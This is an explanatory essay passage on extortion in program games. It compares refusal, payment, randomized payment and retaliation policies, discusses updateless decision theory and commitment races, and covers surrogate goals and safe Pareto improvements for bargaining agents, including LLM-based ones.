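Pay-only-the-committed also weakly dominates Always-pay, which loses 3 to Threaten-if-it-pays for no benefit. No target program can do better than Pay-only-the-committed against these three attackers, because a target can never get more than 0 in this game, or more than −3 once a committed attacker has threatened it.

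If the target thinks the attacker is Always-threaten with probability d, Pay-only-the-committed does better than Always-refuse by 7d on average. When d is one in a hundred, the difference is only 0.07, but Always-refuse has no offsetting advantage. So when the players choose programs simultaneously, even a small chance that the attacker is Always-threaten makes Pay-only-the-committed the better choice for the target, although that program can be extorted.

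Refusing to pay is meant to discourage attackers, but here it can influence only one of two decisions. Somebody first chooses which attacker program to submit, without seeing which program the target will submit, so the target's actual choice can't influence that decision. Once both programs are running, Threaten-if-it-pays decides whether to make a threat, and Pay-only-the-committed deters it just as well as Always-refuse does. Always-refuse would therefore have an advantage over Pay-only-the-committed only if it discouraged people from submitting Always-threaten, which it can't do under simultaneous choice.

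The attacker can follow this reasoning too. If it expects Pay-only-the-committed, its only best reply is Always-threaten, which gets 3 where the other two programs get 0. Repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated programs leads to (3, −3), whatever the order of elimination. Pay-only-the-committed always survives because it is a best reply to every attacker program, and Always-threaten always survives because it is the only best reply to Pay-only-the-committed.

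An attacker can do better by committing to threaten even when it is unsure what its target will submit. Always-threaten earns 3 more than Threaten-if-it-pays against Pay-only-the-committed, 1 less against Always-refuse, and the same against Always-pay. It is therefore the better choice whenever Pay-only-the-committed is more than a third as likely as Always-refuse. If the target never submits Always-pay, this means that the probability of Pay-only-the-committed is above one quarter.

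None of this removes the peaceful equilibria. A target that is certain it won't meet Always-threaten loses nothing by refusing, and an attacker that is certain of refusal has no reason to commit itself. Weak dominance shows only that the peaceful equilibria depend on the target being certain, whereas the extortionate equilibrium between Always-threaten and Pay-only-the-committed holds even if both sides have some doubt. Whether a target has good reason to be certain, or to refuse even when it isn't, is a separate question.

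### Choosing among the equilibria

Folk theorems are more useful for showing what can happen than for predicting what will. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) makes this criticism of the folk theorem for repeated games, which leaves open how players arrive at any particular outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation is at least an obvious candidate, because both players prefer it to joint defection. In extortion, shared preferences don't settle whether the target pays. Payment moves 3 from the target to the attacker and destroys nothing, so neither (0, 0) nor (3, −3) is better for both players. Only the outcomes in which the attacker carries out its threat are wasteful.

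Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their players need much coordination, and give the example of a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office. Many contracts are on offer, and the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think a conversation beforehand would usually solve this, as it does in real life. But the buyer and seller both want a sale, whereas the attacker wants Tribute and the target wants Truce. If each submits the program it prefers, the texts don't match, both programs carry out their punishments, and the result is (−1, −10).

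DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study such failures in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. They point out that earlier work on program games focused on equilibria and neglected what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. They use a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is best given that player's possibly mistaken beliefs about the other.

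In their example, two assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers, who prefer different times but would rather meet than not. One available program insists on its employer's preferred time but gives way if the other program insists unconditionally on its own. This program is much like Pay-only-the-committed and can be exploited in the same way. If each employer thinks the other has probably submitted the flexible program, both submit the unconditional one and no meeting takes place.

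The same can happen with the six programs. An attacker that expects Pay-only-the-committed submits Always-threaten. A target certain it faces Threaten-if-it-pays can submit Always-refuse without expecting to lose anything. Both have acted reasonably on their beliefs, and the result is (−1, −10). Accurate code reading doesn't prevent this, because each program reads the other correctly and then does what its own code requires.

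DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate. Each has a default, and if the two defaults would produce a wasteful outcome, the programs look for an alternative that both accept and that leaves neither worse off. Under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, chiefly that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, no player has a reason to avoid such a program. When both players use one, each gets at least its lowest payoff among the outcomes without waste. In the running example, that minimum is 0 for the attacker and −3 for the target.

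This would spare the target the loss of 10, but it guarantees the target no more than it would get under ordinary extortion. It could also make extortion more attractive. Always-threaten normally loses 1 when it meets Always-refuse, and that loss is the only risk an attacker takes by committing. If both sides can renegotiate and the attacker is sure of at least 0, the attacker loses nothing when a threat fails.

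Another approach is to ask which programs would spread in a population. Duclaux and colleagues use replicator dynamics, a model in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation. The extortion game gives less reason for optimism. Always-refuse and Pay-only-the-committed earn the same as long as every attacker is Threaten-if-it-pays, so nothing in the model keeps Pay-only-the-committed from becoming more common. Once it makes up more than a quarter of such a population, Always-threaten becomes profitable.

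A different notion of equilibrium gives the opposite answer. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, considers players who predict each other correctly and take into account that, had they chosen differently, the other player would have predicted that too. His procedure repeatedly eliminates every outcome that gives some player less than it could secure, until at most one is left. In the simultaneous game underlying the running example, the attacker can secure 0 by leaving, and the target can secure −10 by keeping its money. This rules out both outcomes with harm, since one gives the attacker −1 and the other gives the target −13. The target can then secure 0 by keeping its money, which rules out (3, −3) and leaves only (0, 0).

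Eliminating dominated programs thus leads to extortion, while Fourny's procedure leads to peace. The two methods make different assumptions about what a player may hold fixed. When the target compares Always-refuse with Pay-only-the-committed in the table, it holds the attacker's program fixed. Fourny's players cannot do this, because in his model the attacker would have chosen differently if the target had.

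## Why might a target's refusal prevail over an attacker's commitment?

The argument for paying committed attackers assumes that the target cannot change the attacker's program. Some decision theorists think this is a mistake when the attacker chose its program by predicting the target. They think the target should refuse even after the threat has arrived and it will lose 10 by refusing, because attackers have no reason to threaten a target that reasons this way. This is convincing for attackers that respond to the target's policy. But an attacker may have reasons not to respond that are much the same as the target's reasons for refusing.

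### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

Under causal decision theory, the standard theory in academic work, an agent compares what each available act would cause from now on. An agent that chooses updatelessly follows the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) illustrates the difference with a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, a reliable predictor gives the player $1,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying now gains the player nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying on heads was worth $450 on average (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of not paying was worth nothing. A player who chooses updatelessly therefore pays.

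Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, often gives the same advice for a slightly different reason. The agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that may also run elsewhere, such as inside someone's prediction of the agent. So when it decides whether to pay, it also decides what an accurate predictor will have expected.

In the running example, a causal decision theorist who has made no earlier commitment pays once a committed attacker threatens it. The updateless target instead follows the policy it would have chosen before the threat, which is to refuse, because refusing could be expected to deter attackers that read its code. It cannot make an exception for threats that have already been made, because that exception would cover every threat it has to answer.

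Critics object to what a policy of refusal requires of an unlucky target. Suppose an attacker misreads one refuser in a million. That refuser receives a threat, knows that the attacker will carry it out, and loses 10 by refusing instead of 3 by paying. If nobody will ever read its code again, its refusal deters no one. Defenders reply that the policy's expected loss was 10 in a million, compared with almost 3 for a policy of paying. Critics can accept this arithmetic and still deny that it's a reason to lose 10 now. Philosophers have been slow to accept functional decision theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* is the published report of a referee who recommended accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's paper after major revisions but thought their theory was wrong. The journal rejected the paper.

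The defence against extortion doesn't depend much on which side of this argument is right. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a causal decision theorist can use commitments too. If it expects threats and knows that attackers will read its code, it can submit a program that refuses. The theories disagree about whether an agent that made no such commitment should act as if it had. DiGiovanni thinks updateless refusal by such an agent requires two big assumptions: that the agent can stick to it when the moment comes, and that other agents believe it will. Both hold by assumption in a program game.

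### Which attackers respond to refusal?

Refusal deters an attacker only if the attacker's choice depends on the target's policy. The attacker must predict that policy and prefer leaving the target alone to carrying out a threat that gains it nothing. Threaten-if-it-pays meets both conditions, but Always-threaten behaves the same whether or not the target refuses.

Defenders of refusal respond by asking, as with the messenger and the boulder, whether Always-threaten's author would have submitted it knowing that the target would refuse. If not, a target that refuses committed attackers gives the author no reason to commit.

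But an author can also submit Always-threaten without looking at the target's policy, betting that enough targets will see the commitment and pay. DiGiovanni thinks people who propose firm policies of this kind are too quick to assume that the other side will adapt to them. The target keeps its policy independent of the attacker's because an attacker could exploit any dependence, and it should not be very confident that the attacker won't reason the same way.

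### The symmetry objection

The game of Chicken illustrates the symmetry objection to updateless refusal. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees this and can still swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. According to DiGiovanni, two updateless agents that each ignore the other's demand are playing the same game, with no assurance that either will give way.

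In the running example, the crash is Always-refuse meeting Always-threaten, with the result (−1, −10).

A story about a mayor shows how the problem can escalate. A newly elected mayor has secrets that would make her easy to blackmail. She broadcasts a video of herself undergoing unbreakable hypnosis never to give in, and the blackmailers drop their plans. Soon every new mayor does the same on their first day in office. On the evening of the next election, the winner receives a video of the local crime boss being hypnotised to blackmail the new mayor, whether or not the mayor has been hypnotised to refuse. If this mayor still undergoes the hypnosis, he guarantees that the boss will publish his secrets. He could have protected himself by committing never to watch such a video, but the boss could also have committed to blackmail him regardless.

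The boss wins here because his video arrives before the mayor's first day. Updateless agents would not need the hypnosis, since each can act as if it had committed at the start. But then timing no longer decides who wins. The mayor can refuse as if he had always been committed to refusing, and the boss can carry out his threat as if he had always been committed to doing so.

An argument that either side's commitment prevails has to use some difference between the target and the attacker, such as their payoffs or the kinds of opponents each is likely to meet. Their commitments have the same logical form, since each is a program that gives a fixed answer whatever the other program is. If someone proved from this form alone that the target must win, we could swap the labels and prove that the attacker must win.

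The symmetry might matter less if everyone reasoned alike, because the target could then treat its choice of a fair policy as settling the attacker's choice too. DiGiovanni doubts that we can count on agents reasoning alike. They may face important bargains before they are very good at reasoning about them. Even two agents with the same decision theory may model a problem differently or notice different evidence. There is also no obviously best method for them all to discover, because how well a way of bargaining works depends on whom one bargains with.

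Better commitment technology doesn't solve the problem either. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that credible commitments can help AI systems cooperate, but can also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

### The rock that asks for nine dollars

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a rock to make a related point. (LDT is logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes functional decision theory.) In its game, two players each name a whole-dollar amount of at least $1. If the amounts total $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

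Suppose a logical decision theorist plays against a rock with $9 painted on it. The theorist's best option is to ask for $1, which leaves $9 for the rock. When two logical decision theorists play each other, the situation is symmetrical, and they cannot average more than $5 each. The rock therefore does better against a logical decision theorist than another logical decision theorist would.

The logical decision theorist in the example gives way only to a natural rock, so a clever player would not gain by imitating one. If the theorist sees that someone has become a machine that demands $9, or built one, in order to exploit it, it refuses and both get nothing. A target could apply the same rule to attackers, but it would need to know where the attacker's program came from, as the discussion of delegates and boulders showed.

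The essay also argues more generally that for every method of making decisions, there is some opponent against which a different player would do better. If the method always asks for $1 against the $9 rock, the rock does better against that method than the method does against a copy of itself. If the method sometimes asks for more than $1 against the rock, it gets nothing then and averages less than a player that always asks for $1.

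Defenders of logical decision theory replied that the game is unfair, because the opponent responds to how a player came to demand $9, not just to the demand itself. They said decision theories should be compared only on problems where the payoffs depend on what the player does or would do. The essay's author thought that playing against someone who uses the same theory was a reasonable test. Others replied, as with the boulder, that anyone who put the rock there to collect the $9 is the real opponent.

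Another reply was that the $9 rock gets nothing when it meets a second $9 rock. This reply matters most for extortion because Always-refuse is also a rock. It does well against attackers that adapt and badly against other rocks, so whether a target should submit Always-refuse depends on the attackers it expects to meet.

### How confident does each side need to be?

We can calculate how common adaptable opponents need to be for each side in the running example. An adaptable author reads the other side's program before choosing its own, while a fixed author has already committed unconditionally.

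Let q be the chance that the attacker's author is adaptable. Always-refuse loses nothing against an adaptable author and 10 against a fixed one, so its average loss is 10(1 − q). Pay-only-the-committed loses 3 against either, because an adaptable author reads it and submits Always-threaten. Always-refuse is therefore better if q is above 70 per cent.

An adaptable target author who sees Always-threaten's commitment submits a program that pays, while a fixed refuser doesn't pay. Threaten-if-it-pays gets 0 in both cases, since an adaptable author would answer it with a program that refuses. The attacker therefore does better by committing if the chance that the target's author is adaptable is above 25 per cent, the same threshold as in the first section.

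The attacker and the target are in the same logical position, but the payoffs favour the attacker. It can commit with only a fairly weak expectation that the target will adapt, while the target needs to be fairly sure that the attacker will adapt before committing to refuse.

### What could break the tie?

An attacker loses something by carrying out a threat, but it can always avoid that loss by making no threat. A target facing a committed attacker is harmed whether it gives in or refuses. If the attacker lost 12 instead of 1 by carrying out the threat, it would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the target was adaptable before committing. But this loss favours refusal only when it is large enough relative to the attacker's gain, and extortionists can choose threats that they would lose little by carrying out.

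The attacker may also recover some of what it loses by carrying out a threat. Baumann observes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that doing so makes later threats more credible and can earn respect, as it may for a mafia member or a school bully. He expects reputational effects to hurt threateners more often than they help, but he is far from certain. In the running example, an attacker that loses 1 against a refuser more than recovers the loss if one later target pays 3 as a result.

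The target has a reputation too. Baumann thinks the strongest effect for the victim is that giving in encourages others to try extortion, which may explain why so many people feel they should never give in. Suppose ten attackers read the same target's code. If the target pays committed attackers and all ten commit, it loses 3 to each, or 30 in total. If it refuses, it loses 10 to each attacker that commits anyway, so refusing is better if at most two do.

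The same reasoning applies to an attacker whose program many targets read. With ten targets, Always-threaten comes out ahead if at least three of them adapt and pay. Having more opponents increases what each side can gain or lose, but doesn't change the proportion of them that must adapt. The number of opponents matters more when programs are hard to read, because people then learn what someone will do by watching what they did before. Attackers who can read a refuser's code don't need to see it refuse anyone first.

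Targets could also coordinate. An attacker that had to commit before knowing which target it would meet would lose by committing if more than three quarters of targets refused committed attackers. Each refusal therefore helps protect the other targets, but the refuser bears the loss of 10 alone and would save 7 by paying. Targets with readable programs might solve this by committing to refuse as long as enough others do. Human societies rely more on punishing attackers. Many families would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon where governments suppress it.

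Attackers benefit from each other's firmness in a similar way, since each threat carried out gives later targets more reason to pay. Supporting one another would also be cheaper for attackers than for targets. After each threat carried out, the refuser would need 7 from a fund for targets to be no worse off than if it had paid, while the attacker would need only 1 from a fund for attackers to be no worse off than if it had made no threat.

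Another reason for optimism is that few real agents start out purely calculating. Evolution has given people a readiness to fight back against bullies, and cultures have added norms of fairness and of keeping oaths even to one's own disadvantage. An attacker that expects to meet such people has less reason to commit itself. DiGiovanni also expects aggressive demands to be less common than fair ones, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand. He adds that some of the many possible minds may care less about the risk of conflict than about what they could gain.

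The historical record is mixed. People pay ransoms, and governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often. Evolution and culture have produced bullies as well as people who stand up to them. A strong disposition to punish bullying can also start a fight between two agents that both have it. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each commit to resisting bullies and punishing them heavily, but use slightly different standards for what counts as a reasonable demand. A demand that one considers fair looks like bullying to the other.

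A target should expect threats from the attackers with the least to lose, or the ones most confident that targets will give in, rather than from typical attackers. Suppose that, of a hundred potential attackers, 95 are adaptable and five will commit whatever the target does. A refuser is threatened only by the five and loses 50 in total. Paying would have been better each time, so the refuser's record makes refusal look like a mistake. But if the target had submitted a program that paid committed attackers, all hundred would have committed and it would have lost 300, so refusal is the right policy in this population.

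### Depending on one's first beliefs

The target in that example is right to refuse because its estimate of the population is accurate. An updateless agent must make such estimates before it learns much about the particular opponent. Soto argues that this is the basic weakness of updatelessness as a solution to conflict. The agent follows the policy that looks best according to its initial beliefs, and different agents can start with different beliefs.

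This can go wrong in the running example. Suppose the target is initially 90 per cent confident that the attacker's author is adaptable. It expects Always-refuse to lose 1 on average, which is better than losing 3. The attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the target's author is adaptable, so it expects Always-threaten to gain 1 on average, which is better than 0. Each submits the program that looks best to it, and the result is (−1, −10).

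If an agent learns more about its opponent before deciding and lets this change its policy, the opponent may be able to exploit it. Soto describes a trade-off in which responding to information can help an agent avoid disasters but makes it easier to push around. The agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, an opponent can influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent has not really used them.

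Defenders of updatelessness replied that this makes the updateless agent sound afraid of knowledge. On their account, it can learn whatever it likes, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his argument had never depended on the agent staying ignorant. The difficulty is deciding beforehand which facts should affect its actions. No rule for this works for every set of beliefs an agent might have, and agents that start with different beliefs may choose conflicting policies.

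One suggested compromise was to be updateless about observations but not about reasoning. Such an agent would refuse after seeing a threat if that had been the best policy, but it would always revise the policy when further thought showed it was foolish. It would therefore never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto worried that other agents might not accept the same restriction. If they commit before thinking things through, they can still take advantage of an agent that keeps thinking about what they will do.

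*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed nearly the opposite, which was not to simulate the other side before making one's own commitment. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from causing a disaster.

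Some people expect sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way out, even if nobody has found one yet. Soto thinks this confidence makes sense for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. But he thinks bargaining is more like trying to beat a copy of oneself, because the opponent improves at the same rate. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share, and it isn't obvious which will improve faster.

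It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better over time. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who stake everything on the bet with the highest average return and may go broke before they see that return. Agents that adapt to their opponents avoid the worst outcomes, so they might last longer, but they might also lose most of what they have to those who exploit them.

Another reply was that a target could pay committed attackers some of the time, just rarely enough that committing loses money on average. This reduces the damage compared with always refusing when the attacker has already committed, but it still deters only attackers that look at the target's policy before they commit.

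## Should a target refuse, retaliate or sometimes pay?

A target that writes its policy in advance can always pay, always refuse, refuse and then retaliate, or decide at random whether to pay. Each policy changes what an attacker can expect to gain from a threat, and we can use the running example to calculate by how much.

### How many refusers protect everyone?

Consider an attacker that cannot read code and has bound itself to carry out its threats. A share s of targets refuse and the rest pay. Let D be the demand, C the attacker's cost of carrying out the threat, and R the further loss that a retaliating target inflicts on it. On average, a threat brings the attacker

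D(1 − s) − (C + R)s.

The attacker's expected gain is negative when s, the share of targets that refuse, is above D / (D + C + R). In the running example, D is 3 and C is 1, so without retaliation more than three quarters of targets have to refuse. If the refusers also retaliate, R is 4 and more than three eighths is enough. A larger demand raises the threshold. Without retaliation, an attacker that asks for 9, still less than the 10 the target would lose, gives up only if more than nine tenths of targets refuse.

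Above the threshold, this attacker leaves every target alone, including those that would have paid, because it cannot tell them apart from the rest.

Payers lose this protection once attackers can read each target's code. An attacker would find and threaten a payer even if only one target in a thousand paid, because it would not have to guess each target's policy from how the others behave. But a refuser no longer depends on other targets, because its own policy protects it, at least from attackers that read its code before they commit.

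### Paying with a limited probability

A readable target can make the attacker uncertain again by leaving its decision to chance. Yudkowsky suggested a rule of this kind for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything.

Suppose the sum is $10, the responder thinks an even split is fair, and the proposer offers $4. The proposer would keep $6 if the responder accepted, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages just under $5, which is less than it would have got by offering an even split. The responder still averages about $3.33, whereas it would get nothing if it rejected every unfair offer. If the proposer offers $1, it would keep $9, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/9.

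The same method works for threats. In one game of Chicken, a driver who holds firm gets 5 if the other swerves, each driver gets −100 in a crash, and a fair coin toss over who swerves gives each an average of 2. If one driver commits to holding firm and the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver averages 5p − 100(1 − p). This is less than 2 when p is below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. The other driver can therefore swerve 97 per cent of the time and still leave the committed driver worse off than with the coin toss.

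In the running example, the fair result for the target is that nobody makes a threat, which gives the attacker 0. As the first section showed, a committed attacker profits only if the chance of payment is above one quarter, or above five eighths if refusal brings retaliation, so the target has to pay less often than that. These limits are the deterrence thresholds stated as rates of payment instead of refusal. One target that refuses three quarters of the time gives an attacker the same average payoff as a population in which three quarters refuse.

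The table shows the average result after a committed attacker has made its threat. The target would pay very slightly less often than the fractions given, so that the attacker loses a little.

| Target's policy | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 3 | −3 |
| Pay one quarter of the time, otherwise refuse | 0 | −8.25 |
| Always refuse | −1 | −10 |
| Pay five eighths of the time, otherwise retaliate | 0 | −6 |
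| Always refuse and retaliate | −5 | −11 |

Retaliation adds 1 to the target's loss each time it is used, but lowers the target's average loss from 8.25 to 6. Refusing and retaliating hurts the attacker more than refusing alone, so the target can refuse less often.

With these policies, a target also needs less confidence that it faces an adaptable author. Always refusing was better than paying committed attackers only if the chance of an adaptable author was above 70 per cent. That threshold falls to about 64 per cent for a target that pays just under a quarter of the time, and to 50 per cent with retaliation. The symmetry objection still applies to attackers that commit without looking at the target's policy.

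The saving is modest in the running example because the attacker loses so little by carrying out the threat. In Chicken, the committed driver risks losing 100 points to gain a few, so a 3 per cent chance of a crash is enough to deter it. If the attacker in the running example lost 0.1 instead of 1 by carrying out the threat, the target could pay only about 3 per cent of the time, which is hardly different from always refusing.

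### What the rule takes for granted

The attacker must not be able to predict the random draw. If the target's program uses a random number generator whose starting value is in the code, an attacker can run the generator and threaten only when the target will pay. The target needs a source of randomness outside its program, with the draw made after the attacker has committed.

The attacker must also lose something whenever the target refuses. An attacker that withdraws after a refusal gains 0.75 on average from a target that pays a quarter of the time, and it can try again. Proposers in the ultimatum game can exploit the rule similarly if they are allowed a second offer. A proposer that first tries to keep $9 succeeds about half the time. If it offers an even split after a rejection, it averages about $7 overall. A target that can read code can check whether the attacker will carry out the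 threat after one refusal, and pay nothing if it won't.

To calculate the limit, the target must also know the attacker's payoffs, which the attacker's code may not reveal. Suppose the target believes that the attacker loses 1 by carrying out the threat, but the true loss is 0.2. A target that pays a quarter of the time then gives the attacker an average profit of 0.6. Attackers therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose by carrying out their threats. The advice for a target that knows nothing about the attacker's payoffs is to refuse outright, which brings back the difficulty of the boulder and the bank.

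Finally, the two sides need roughly the same idea of what is fair. If someone offers $4 out of $10 in good faith to a responder who thinks $5 is fair, the deal fails about one time in six and both get nothing. An honest offer of $1 would fail about four times in nine. The responder could revise its idea of fairness after many failed deals, but then proposers would have a reason to keep making low offers until it did. When a negotiation covers many issues at once, the two sides may disagree so widely about what is fair that the rule is nearly as destructive as never giving in.

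### The power to punish is also a power to extort

Retaliation helped the target in every calculation above, but only because the target used it solely against threats. Suppose instead that the target can strike whenever it likes, and that a strike lowers its own payoff by 1 and the attacker's by 4. Before, the attacker could always secure 0 by leaving the target alone. Now the target can keep its money and strike anyway, so the attacker's minmax payoff falls from 0 to −4. By the folk theorem for programs, some equilibria now give a negative payoff to an attacker that has threatened nobody.

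If the attacker has money of its own, the target can become an extortionist too, by demanding 3 and threatening to strike if the attacker refuses. The target gains 3 if the attacker pays and loses 1 by carrying out the threat, the same payoffs the attacker faced when making the original threat. The target therefore profits on average if the chance of payment is above one quarter. The attacker would lose 3 by paying and 4 by refusing, so it has a reason to pay once the threat is binding.

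Someone who sees only that an agent has acquired the means to strike back cannot tell whether it will use them defensively. Reading the agent's program helps, because a program that strikes only those who threaten it looks different from one that strikes everyone who doesn't pay. But the agent and whoever reads its program still need a common understanding of what counts as a threat.

If the attacker believes that the target owes it 3 for past work, its baseline is the outcome in which the target has paid. When the target announces that it will strike anyone who tries to collect, the attacker sees it as an extortionist, willing to accept a loss to keep 3 that isn't its own. The target's baseline is the situation before anyone demanded anything, so it sees the attacker as the extortionist. If both run programs that punish extortion and neither pays, the result can be (−5, −11), with each convinced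 that it acted in self-defence. A target that misreads a harmless program can cause similar damage.

### When a community does the punishing

Targets can share punishment by reporting attackers, so that others refuse to deal with them. Targets then don't have to retaliate alone, but everyone whose reports count gains a new way to harm others. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) shows that the ability to make such reports can destroy the cooperation it was meant to support.

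In the model, an employer deals with a long series of workers, each for one period. The worker chooses how hard to work, and the employer then decides what to pay him. Later workers cannot see what happened, but the worker sends them a message. If he complains, they can punish the employer by refusing to work hard. An employer that cares enough about the future therefore pays workers who deserve it, and workers make an effort because they expect to be paid.

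Barron and Guo then let each worker commit to a threat, seen only by the employer, to make his message depend on what he is paid. Suppose his effort costs him 2, and the employer pays him 3 to avoid a complaint. He gains 1 by working. But he could do nothing, demand 2.90 and threaten to complain if the employer refuses. The complaint would do the employer as much damage as before, so an employer that was willing to pay 3 is willing to pay 2.90, and the worker gains 2.90. Every worker can reason like this, and the only equilibrium outcome is that nobody works and nobody gets paid.

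In the model, checking whether a payment took place helps prevent false complaints only under narrow conditions, because an investigation may confirm that the employer withheld the money without revealing whether the worker had earned it. Investigating the worker's effort usually helps more, because complaints from people who seem to have worked can then carry more weight. Barron and Guo call the harm that a worker can trigger his leverage, and their remedy is to make leverage depend on effort. When the evidence of effort is imperfect, even a shirker may keep some leverage, so the employer has to let workers earn more than enough to compensate them for their effort.

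A continuing relationship between the employer and each worker can also help, if the employer does better in it after refusing to pay a shirker. But the relationship has to be valuable. In a version with one further interaction, it can support effort that costs at most three times the difference in value between a good and a bad relationship. If making threats is costly, so that only some workers make them, the employer's best arrangement usually involves weaker punishments, which also lead honest workers to make less effort.

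Barron and Guo point to real cases of the same problem. Some Airbnb hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and wrote scathing reviews of those who asked for refunds. On eBay, sellers threatened buyers with negative reviews to stop them from complaining. Barron and Guo acknowledge that not everyone misuses such systems, and that people in their model who strictly prefer to tell the truth would not, so these examples don't show that extortion always ruins a reputation system.

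The same problem could arise if a community of programs shunned anyone whom a target accused of extortion. A program could demand 3 from a harmless one and threaten to accuse it of extortion if it refused. Proof that the two had fought, or that one had refused to pay the other, would not show who was responsible. The community would need to check the accused program's code for a threat and also check what the accuser had done. Readable code makes this easier than it is for Airbnb, but the disagreement about baselines remains.

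### Making failed threats less harmful

Refusal, random payment and retaliation all reduce the attacker's expected gain, but the target still suffers when an attacker carries out its threat. Another approach is to leave the bargaining unchanged and make the threatened act less harmful. Baumann proposed doing this with surrogate goals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him. He gives it the additional goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, and makes it care about this exactly as much as about preventing the advertising.

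Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Bob's agent is as likely to give in as before, and Alice would lose just as much by carrying out the threat. But if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

In the running example, the attacker would threaten to destroy 1 unit of its own money. If the target pays, the result is still (3, −3). If it refuses and the attacker follows through, the result is (−1, 0) instead of (−1, −10). A target that pays a quarter of the time would lose 0.75 on average, instead of 8.25 under the original threat. The attacker's expected payoff is the same under both threats, so the change gives it no new reason to make them.

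The attacker also has no reason to switch to the harmless threat if both threats work equally well. The target can give it a reason by being slightly more willing to pay under the harmless threat, or slightly less willing under the original one. Oesterheld and colleagues point out a drawback of the second option. An attacker that fails to notice the surrogate goal might still make the original threat, and the target would then give in less often than before.

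A surrogate goal works only if the attacker believes in it. Bob doesn't actually care whether Alice burns her money, and an agent that took this into account would refuse every time. Alice would then go back to threatening him with advertising. One method that Oesterheld and colleagues propose for agents based on language models has three steps. The model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat. The model then decides whether to give in, using a fresh copy of the conversation that has the translated threat in place of the original and doesn't mention surrogate goals. If the detection and translation are accurate, the model can't treat a surrogate threat more lightly than an ordinary one, because nothing in the copy shows that the threat was a surrogate.

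Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents play a game that leaves no side worse off, however they would otherwise have played it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the general idea with an example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to claim it with an army. If both send armies, they go to war and each country gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

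The countries can tell their representatives to send a political leader without an army, but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a game with the same structure and payoffs as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives will play it the same way, so they will clash exactly when they would otherwise go to war. But a clash between leaders harms nobody, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The countries need not predict how often their representatives would clash, or agree on who should have the desert.

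Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army while the other sent only its leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs can enforce the arrangement in equilibrium, provided the original way of playing gives each side at least its minmax payoff. A program can check whether the other side has submitted a matching instruction and send an army if it hasn't. Where programs can't be read, weaker promises may sometimes be enough. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the other side can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions.

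### When a safe improvement is hard to find

Not every game has an easy improvement of this kind. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers agreements in which the players keep their own preferences and first play a symbolic game, whose result determines what they do in the real game and what they pay each other. To preserve the original game's structure, such an agreement can change a player's payoffs only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant.

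This rules out an improvement in the game between the six programs, even if the attacker and target can pay each other. Peace, at (0, 0), and successful extortion, at (3, −3), both waste nothing, so an agreement can't improve either result for one side without making it worse for the other. Both results must therefore stay the same. Any multiplication and addition that leaves the target's 0 and −3 unchanged also leaves its other payoffs unchanged, including the −10. A surrogate goal avoids this problem because the target's program no longer has the same preferences as its owner. The program bargains as if it could lose 10, while the owner loses nothing.

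Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe an arrangement that uses an outside investor and works in almost any game where some outcomes waste value. In the running example, the two sides would agree that if Always-threaten met Always-refuse, the attacker would do no harm, but the attacker would pay the investor 1 and the target would pay the investor 10. Each would be as badly off as if the attacker had carried out the threat. An investor who thought this had a one in ten chance of happening would pay up to 1.1 in advance for the right to that money. The attacker and target would share the price, so both would come out ahead.

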